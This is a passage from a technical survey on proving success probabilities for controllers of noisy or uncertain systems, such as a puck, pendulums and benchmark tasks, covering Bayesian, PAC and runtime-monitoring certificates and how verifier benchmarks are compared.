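The walk has one unknown number, but a machine may have unknown equations of motion. In work first released in 2021, Wicker and colleagues learn the equations with a Bayesian neural network. This kind of network has a probability distribution over its weights, rather than one value for each weight. The distribution, called the posterior, combines a prior distribution with the evidence in the data. Where data are scarce, many weights remain plausible, so the predictions vary more.

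The method divides the state space into cells and works backwards from a deadline, as in dynamic programming. For each cell and time step, the program computes a lower bound on the success probability as follows:

1. It sets a level v, the highest bound already computed for nearby cells at the next time step.
2. It draws weights from the posterior and widens each draw into a small box of weights.
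3. It uses interval bound propagation to enclose every next state that the cell, the box of weights and a limited range of noise can produce. The range contains 99% of the noise in each state variable.
4. It accepts the box of weights if every cell that the enclosure touches has a bound of at least v.

The new bound is v times the posterior probability of the accepted boxes, times 0.99 for each state variable.

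To find a policy, the program repeats this calculation for a range of actions in each cell and keeps the action with the highest bound. The resulting policy has the highest proven bound that this choice of cells and actions allows, but another policy might have a higher true probability.

The test system is a puck with two position and two velocity variables, and two forces push it towards a goal. The first layout has one obstacle, the second has three, and the third has five interleaved triangles. The training data for the first layout contained at most 7,500 observed steps. Wicker and colleagues compared a policy learned by ordinary model-based reinforcement learning with the one that maximises the bound.

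| Layout and policy | Simulated success | Average lower bound | Cells with a bound above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle, learned | 78.9% | 21.2% | 63.9% |
| One obstacle, maximised | 94% | 78.9% | 80.8% |
| Three obstacles, learned | 80.5% | 19.2% | 48.4% |
| Three obstacles, maximised | 94% | 59.7% | 62.4% |
| Zigzag, learned | 81.5% | 18.9% | 19.3% |
| Zigzag, maximised | 100% | 71.0% | 91.0% |

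Maximising the bound more than tripled its average in every layout. Certification over 50 steps took six hours on 90 logical processor cores, and synthesis took eight hours. The averages are taken over the whole state space, so they do not show whether a policy meets a threshold from every initial state.

The printed formula also seems too strict to produce some of these figures. With four state variables, the noise factor is 0.99⁴, or 96.1%. This caps the bound for any cell outside the goal, and the cap falls with each further step needed to reach the goal. In the first layout, the maximised policy's bound averages 97.6% over the cells where it is above zero. Under the formula, at least two-fifths of those cells would have to lie in the goal to give that average. The program may have treated the noise differently from the formula.

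### What the Bayesian bound covers

The Bayesian bound combines the noise and the uncertainty about the equations in a single probability, with no separate confidence level. Wicker and colleagues state that their results hold only for the posterior they use. Computing the exact posterior is intractable, so they compare two approximations. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo represents the posterior by a set of samples, while variational inference fits a simpler distribution, here a Gaussian.

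In the one-obstacle layout, switching from the first model to the second raised the learned policy's average bound from 21.2% to 39.9%. The second model's uncertainty about the equations was five to ten times smaller, but variational inference is known to underestimate uncertainty. An overconfident model can give a higher bound even if the real puck is no safer.

A second problem is that the calculation draws new weights at every time step, whereas the real equations stay the same throughout a run. Suppose the data leave two equally likely values for the walk's down-probability, 0.7 and 0.9. If a new value is drawn at each step, the walk has an overall down-probability of 0.8 and succeeds 98.8% of the time. If one value is drawn for the whole run, the walk succeeds 95.3% of the time with 0.7 and 99.9% with 0.9, for an average of 97.6%. The first calculation overestimates the success probability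 because errors in the model cancel out over time.

Simulating the policies on the real system would test the model, but the paper is unclear about whether its simulations do this. The text describes the plotted runs as simulations of the learned network, while according to a caption, the runs of the maximised policies were simulated in the real environment.

Later work has moved towards guarantees that hold with a stated confidence over the data. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, published by Gracia and colleagues in 2024. The method learns a set of distributions that should contain the true noise distribution, then builds a finite model that allows for all of them. It uses a grid, which becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. Wu and colleagues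 use polynomial certificates instead.

### Known equations and unknown noise

Their method, presented in March 2026, assumes that the equations are known and that the disturbances are independent draws from one unknown distribution. The engineer has M sampled disturbances. The certificate is a function h that satisfies two conditions:

- h(x) ≤ 0 at every unsafe state that the system can reach in one step from a safe state.
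- h(f(x, d)) ≥ γh(x) at every safe state x and for every disturbance d, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

If h is positive at the current safe state, it is also positive at the next state, so the system remains safe. Requiring this for every possible disturbance is often too strict, so the program imposes the second condition only for the M samples, but still at every safe state. For polynomial systems, the program is semidefinite, with one sum-of-squares constraint per sample.

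The resulting guarantee is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Let S be the set of safe states where h is positive. The full statement is:

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the samples, if S is not empty, then from every state in S the system stays in S for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k.

"Probably" refers to the confidence 1 − δ, and "approximately" to the error ε allowed at each step. If h has m adjustable coefficients and depends linearly on them, a sufficient number of samples is

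M ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + m).

The formula limits the total probability of bad disturbances, meaning those that violate the second condition at some safe state. If a certificate is chosen before seeing the data and its bad disturbances have a total probability above ε, all M samples miss them with probability at most δ once M reaches ln(1/δ)/ε. This follows from the reasoning behind the 3/n rule for simulations. But the program chooses h to fit the samples, which makes it easier for a poor certificate to pass, so the formula requires extra samples for each coefficient.

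The definition of a bad disturbance covers all safe states at once, so the guarantee extends to several steps. Whatever the current state, the next disturbance is bad with probability at most ε, and the probability that none of k consecutive disturbances is bad is at least (1 − ε)^k.

One benchmark is the system

x' = x + 0.1(y + xd)

y' = y + 0.1(−x + x³/3 − y),

where the safe set is the disc of radius 1. The disturbance d lies between −0.6 and 0.6 but is rarely near either end. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the method guarantees five safe steps with probability at least 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, at 99.9% confidence. A polynomial of degree 4 in two variables has 15 coefficients, so the formula requires 4,382 samples. The certified set S covers 64.5% of the disc, and the computation took 463 seconds.

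A degree-8 certificate that allows for every disturbance in the range took four seconds to compute, covers 45.4% of the disc, and guarantees safety forever with certainty. The sampled certificate covers more states, but its guarantee falls to 36.6% after 100 steps. Raising the 100-step guarantee to 95% would take about 85,000 samples, each of which adds a constraint to the optimisation.

### What reaching a target adds

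A reach-avoid certificate must also prove progress towards the target, which Wu and colleagues left to future work. A follow-up paper, *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026), changes the second condition to require γ > 1 and to apply only outside the target.

Now h has to grow by at least the factor γ at every step. If h never exceeds H outside the target, a run that starts with h at least β reaches the target within K = ⌊log(H/β)/log(γ)⌋ + 1 steps. With M samples as before, the reach-avoid probability is at least (1 − ε)^K, with confidence 1 − δ. For example, if γ = 1.1 and H is ten times β, then K is 25, and ε = 0.01 gives a bound of 77.8%.

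In the follow-up, the target is a set that no disturbance can push the system out of. A run that reaches it stays safe forever, so the bound no longer falls with time. Wu and colleagues prove that a closed and bounded safe set must contain such a target if the system has any chance of staying safe forever. The proof assumes continuous dynamics and noise that can come arbitrarily close to every value in its range.

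The follow-up also addresses a problem with how the March program counts coefficients. If the program fits a shared sum-of-squares multiplier to the samples, m should include the multiplier's coefficients. As printed, the March program shares one multiplier across all samples but counts only the coefficients of h. In the benchmark above, a multiplier of degree 10 would add 66 coefficients, which would lower the five-step bound supported by the 4,382 samples to 81.5%. The follow-up mostly avoids this reduction by choosing the multipliers with a separate data set, which leaves one extra coefficient to count.

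Requiring progress under every sampled disturbance is still much stricter than requiring it on average. In the walk, an up-step from position 1 followed by a down-step returns to position 1. If h were positive there, its value at position 1 would have to be larger than itself, which is impossible. Once the samples include both kinds of step, no certificate of this form can prove anything from position 1, although the walk succeeds 98.8% of the time.

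A RASM requires progress only on average, so its verifier would have to estimate averages from the samples. The March paper has a second method that does this for safety, with an allowance τ for sampling error. It worked on a jet engine model where the first method found no certificate for any ε up to 0.99. However, its guarantee covers only one step, and its confidence applies to each state separately. The states where the estimate is wrong depend on the data, and a run may visit them. Wu and colleagues propose to address this problem with a finite set of check points and Lipschitz constants. The second method also needs far more data, and in the benchmark above its formula requires at least 21 million samples for τ = 0.01.

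### Testing the certificate on the running system

Even a careful estimate becomes outdated if the machine or its surroundings change. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* presents a statistical test of a certificate's decrease condition that runs alongside the system. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and repeatedly bets against the certificate, gaining when the certificate's value V is higher than the condition allows on average. If the condition holds, no betting strategy can increase the expected wealth. By the maximal inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, so an alarm at that level has a false-alarm rate of at most δ over the whole run.

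Suppose a robot moves forward by 0.01 at each step or slips back by the same distance, and in the model it slips with probability 1/4. The monitor scores a slip as +3/4 and a forward step as −1/4, so the average score is zero if the model is right. The monitor always stakes half its wealth, so a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. An alarm triggers when the wealth reaches 1,000, which gives a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%. If the robot actually slips half the time, the wealth typically reaches this threshold after about 75 steps.

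An alarm is evidence that the certificate no longer proves its bound, although the controller may still meet the threshold. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that the proof still holds, because the monitor tests only the states the run visits and may need many steps to detect a small error.

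## What the benchmark tasks do and do not compare

The bounds proved for noisy controllers range from 33% to 99.9999%. They come from different systems and rest on different assumptions, so a higher bound does not by itself mean a better method. The table shows the main cases side by side.

| Case | State variables | Noise | Horizon | Policy | Bound | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
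| Balancing pendulum, Žikelić and colleagues | 2 | Triangular | Infinite | Trained | 92.1% | The state never leaves the box |
| Balancing pendulum, Badings and colleagues | 2 | Triangular | Infinite | Trained | 99.9999% | The state never leaves the box |
| Swing-up pendulum, Neustroev and colleagues | 2 | Brownian | Infinite | Fixed | 95% | The controller reacts at every instant |
| Swing-up pendulum, Kong and colleagues | 2 | Brownian | Infinite | Fixed or trained | 95% | The controller reacts at every instant |
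| Pendulum on a grid, Omidi and colleagues | 2 | Truncated normal | Infinite | Computed | None, only an estimate | The sampled grid model matches the pendulum |
| Drifting system, Xue | 2 | Bounded | Infinite | Part of the system | 83% | The certificate also holds in a strip that the check left out |
| Nine rooms in stages, CLAPS | 2 | Triangular | Infinite | Trained | 33.0% | Runs hit no walls away from the route |
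| Nine rooms after a spill, Lutz and colleagues | 2 | Bounded | Infinite | Reused | 34.4% | The user knows where the change is |
| Puck with one obstacle, Wicker and colleagues | 4 | Noise and uncertain equations | 50 steps | Trained | 78.9% on average | The learned distribution over models is right |
| Sampled disturbances, Wu and colleagues | 2 | Unknown | 5 steps | Part of the system | 95.1%, safety only | The samples are independent (99.9% confidence) |

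Similar numbers can mean different things. The two nine-room results are almost equal, but CLAPS could use all nine rooms, while Lutz and colleagues had one room unavailable and better certificates for the individual stages. The 95.1% reported by Wu and colleagues doesn't involve a target.

### One name, several pendulums

"Inverted pendulum" refers to at least four tasks, three of which have noise. The fourth comes from *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), which tests a verifier for neural controllers in systems without random noise. The last column compares the largest acceleration from the motor with the largest from gravity.

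| Version | Start | Success | Noise in the velocity | Motor against gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Žikelić and colleagues, Badings and colleagues | Within 0.3 of upright and at rest | Angle and velocity within 0.2 | At most 0.02 per 0.05 s | 11 to 1 |
| Neustroev and colleagues, Kong and colleagues | Within 45 degrees of hanging down | Rod above the horizontal, velocity at most 4 | Typically 0.45 per 0.05 s | 8 to 1 |
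| Omidi and colleagues | Any permitted state | Stay within 0.3 radians and 0.6 radians per second forever | At most 0.075 per 0.1 s | 0.3 to 1 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Leaning by 1.0 to 1.175 radians | Lean between 0 and 1 radian from step 10 to step 20 | None | No stated limit on the motor |

The state box extends 0.7 from zero in the first version, while velocities in the swing-up version can reach 20. Over the same time, the noise in the swing-up version is typically about 55 times as large as in the first.

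The grid version differs most because it has no target and therefore no reach-avoid probability. A low probability near the edge of the permitted range is due to the weak motor, so a better certificate could not raise it.

### Which scores one can compare

Comparisons are safest within a single experiment. Badings and colleagues ran four versions of their program on the same tasks, with the same hardware, time limit and number of seeds, so the changes to the certificate and the Lipschitz bounds are the likely reason the pendulum's highest proven threshold rose from 80% to 99.9999%. The swing-up times of 129 and 423 seconds are also comparable, because Kong and colleagues ran both methods on the same fixed controller with the same threshold.

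The 92.1% from 2022 and the later 99.9999% are for the same balancing task, and in both cases the program trained the policy, but the experiments differ in time limit, network size and number of runs. The baseline of Badings and colleagues is nearly the same method as in 2022 but reached only 80% on the pendulum, about 12 percentage points lower, which shows how much such details matter.

The 95% for the swing-up task and the 99.9999% for balancing are thresholds that the experimenters chose in advance, not the highest bounds that the method could prove. One therefore cannot rank them, even apart from the difference in tasks.

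Scores for fixed and trained policies also measure different things. For example, the 2022 loop repaired two policies that it could not certify unchanged. A method that scores well when training is allowed may be of little use to someone who has to certify an existing controller.

### What else distorts the numbers

Žikelić and colleagues ran their program at several thresholds and reported the highest that passed. This doesn't weaken the proof, since a sound verifier accepts only valid certificates, but it makes the score depend on the number of attempts. If each of five thresholds independently has a 30% chance of passing in a single run, the chance that at least one passes is 83%. An equally good method given fewer attempts would tend to score lower.

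Repeated runs help, but with ten seeds the result still depends heavily on chance. A version that finishes on 75% of seeds on average would meet the eight-out-of-ten standard of Badings and colleagues about 53% of the time.

The average times also need careful interpretation. For collision avoidance at the 80% threshold, the full method averages 69 seconds, with two timeouts. That average must exclude the runs that timed out, because two 30-minute runs alone would raise it to 360 seconds. Counting them at the time limit gives an average of 415 seconds. The same method had no timeouts on this task at any higher threshold, so the two failures were probably due more to chance in training than to the difficulty of the specification.

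The choice of regions can affect a task's difficulty more than the equations do. On the 2D system, the baseline that proved 99.9% in the original layout failed to prove 80% in the hard one, with the same equations. For the balancing pendulum, moving the unsafe strips from a lean of 0.6 to 0.4 would cut their distance from the initial set from 0.3 to 0.1. Any certificate for the same threshold would then need to be able to rise three times as steeply.

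The effect of tuning is harder to see. Badings and colleagues used common settings for the tasks with two state variables and separate settings for each task with three state variables. They kept the settings the same for all four versions of the program, which is fair in one sense, but settings that suit the full method may not suit the baseline. A table with only the best settings for each task would also omit how badly those settings can do on other tasks.

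Akinwande and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing the settings they had chosen for each rival program with those its developers had used in competition. They found that they had run CORA with a single default, whereas its developers tune it for each task. CORA's verdicts stayed the same with the proper settings, but the sets it had computed before were needlessly large, so the team replaced all of its results.

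Most of the noisy tasks have only two state variables, so their scores are weak evidence of how a method would perform on systems with more variables. Tasks with more variables are not necessarily harder, though. The five-variable Brownian system, for example, has a simple polynomial certificate.

### Simulation and the missing gap

A proven bound can be low because the policy often fails or because the proof is loose. Simulating the certified policy would help distinguish these causes. Suppose a pendulum policy has a proven bound of 92.1% and succeeds in all of 10,000 runs from one initial state. Its failure rate from that state is then below 0.03%, with 95% confidence, so nearly all of the 7.9% gap between the bound and 100% is due to the loose proof. If only 93% of the runs succeeded, further work on the certificate would barely raise the bound, and the designer should improve the policy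 instead.

The simulation has to look for bad initial states, because an average over random starts can be much higher than the bound even when the bound is tight.

Xue's figures are the most informative. In both of his tests, the best bound came within about three percentage points of the simulated success rate, so another bound could be only slightly better. Xia and Cosner, Kong et al., and Wicker et al. also report simulated success rates, but the bounds in Wicker et al. are averages, which don't show the gap between the bound and the success rate at any one state.

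Žikelić and colleagues give no simulated success rates for their certified policies, and the CLAPS paper shows only plotted runs. Badings and colleagues list thresholds and running times in their main results, but not success rates. Simulation would take too little computing time to justify leaving these rates out. Checking a 99.9999% success probability from one initial state takes about three million runs without a failure. At a hundred steps per run, the policy network would need about 20 trillion arithmetic operations, which is a small amount for the graphics card they used.

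### Benchmarks without random noise

Verification of neural controllers without random noise has a more established set of tasks. Akinwande and colleagues use 12 tasks from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, a competition for verification programs. Their program, CLIPPER, puts linear bounds around the controller and the physics and follows them through the whole run. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into smaller pieces, an approach called branch and bound.

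The table gives the running times of CLIPPER and CORA, the closest competing tool. TORA is a benchmark task in which a rotating weight has to stabilise a cart.

| Task | State variables | Steps | Units in the controller's layers | True specification? | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 5 × 20 | Yes | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| TORA 1 | 4 | 20 | 3 × 100 | Yes | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
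| TORA 2 | 4 | 10 | 3 × 20 | No | 0.3 s | 17.3 s |
| TORA 3 | 4 | 10 | 3 × 20 | No | 0.1 s | 1.4 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 1 × 500 | Yes | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | 2 × 25 | No | 0.2 s | 0.7 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | 100, 100, 20 | No | 14.6 s | Failed |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3 × 64 | Yes | 3.5 s | Failed |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 3 × 64 | Yes | Failed | Failed |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | 2 × 256 | Yes | Failed | Failed |
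| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 2 × 64 | Yes | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 2 × 64 | Yes | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |

Akinwande and colleagues count ten tasks as solved by CLIPPER, eight by CORA and seven by immrax. But four of the specifications are false, and on those a program gets credit for computing the set of reachable states. If only proofs count, CLIPPER solves six tasks, CORA five and immrax three.

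One of the "true" specifications, TORA 1, can't hold as printed. The time step is one second, and the cart's position x₁ and velocity x₂ have to stay within 2 of zero for 20 steps. Apart from the effect of a push of at most 0.1 from the weight, each step doubles x₁² + x₂². Even if the weight always pushes against this growth, the sum is above 8 by the fifth step from any permitted start, so at least one of the two variables has left its range. Five of the six programs still reported a proof. The experiments probably used a shorter step. With a step of 0.1 seconds, the cart would stay well inside the limits.

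The 12 tasks also leave part of CLIPPER untested. It can split on the state or on individual neurons, but it never split on a neuron in these tasks because the physics caused most of the looseness. Akinwande and colleagues therefore added an emergency braking system with only two state variables and a large network that processes images. On that system, an earlier method had left 3,868 of 10,000 cells neither proved safe nor refuted, so a small state space doesn't guarantee an easy problem.

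### What random noise would add

The airplane task's 12 variables are not comparable with the balancing pendulum's two because the verification problems differ. CLIPPER follows runs from a small initial set for at most 50 steps, whereas a RASM has to meet its conditions across the whole state box, and its guarantee has no time limit.

CLIPPER already handles disturbances within a given range, as in the unicycle task, but it assumes the worst case, so it gives no probability. It would also reject the hand-built controller for the balancing pendulum, because disturbances that always push the rod outwards could hold it at a lean of about 0.44.

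A verifier could compute a probability by dividing the noise into cells and following each combination. With two noise variables and four cells for each, one step has 16 combinations and 20 steps have more than 10²⁴. Merging similar states after each step avoids this growth but brings back a grid over the state space. With ten cells per axis, the airplane's grid would have a trillion cells.

A method that takes less computation is to choose a range that contains each step's noise with probability 1 − ε and verify the system against every disturbance in that range. If the steps are independent, a successful proof over T steps gives a reach-avoid probability of at least (1 − ε)^T. Guaranteeing 95% over 50 steps requires an ε of at most about 0.1%. A probabilistic benchmark could then include noise-free verifiers, although their bounds would be pessimistic because each proof must hold for the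 worst disturbances in the range.

### What a fair comparison would fix and report

A shared benchmark should publish each task as code, including the equations, time step, noise distribution and all regions. Leaving the modelled region should count as failure. The benchmark should also supply the weights of the starting policies and keep two rankings, one for methods that certify these policies unchanged and one for methods that may retrain them. Every method should get the same hardware, total time, thresholds and seeds, and developers should tune their settings on tasks that are not used in the rankings.

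For each task, the results should then include:

- the number of seeds that succeeded at every threshold, with timeouts included in the running times;
- the proven bound next to simulated success rates from the worst initial states found;
- the time spent on training and tuning as well as on the final proof.

Some tasks should have a known answer below 100%. On the 2D system and the balancing pendulum, the best policy never fails, so no bound on its reach-avoid probability can be too high, and an unsound program could go unnoticed. The walk on positions 0 to 4 would be a useful addition because its exact answer, 98.8%, would reveal errors such as the 99.9% that the 2022 rescaling formula can return.
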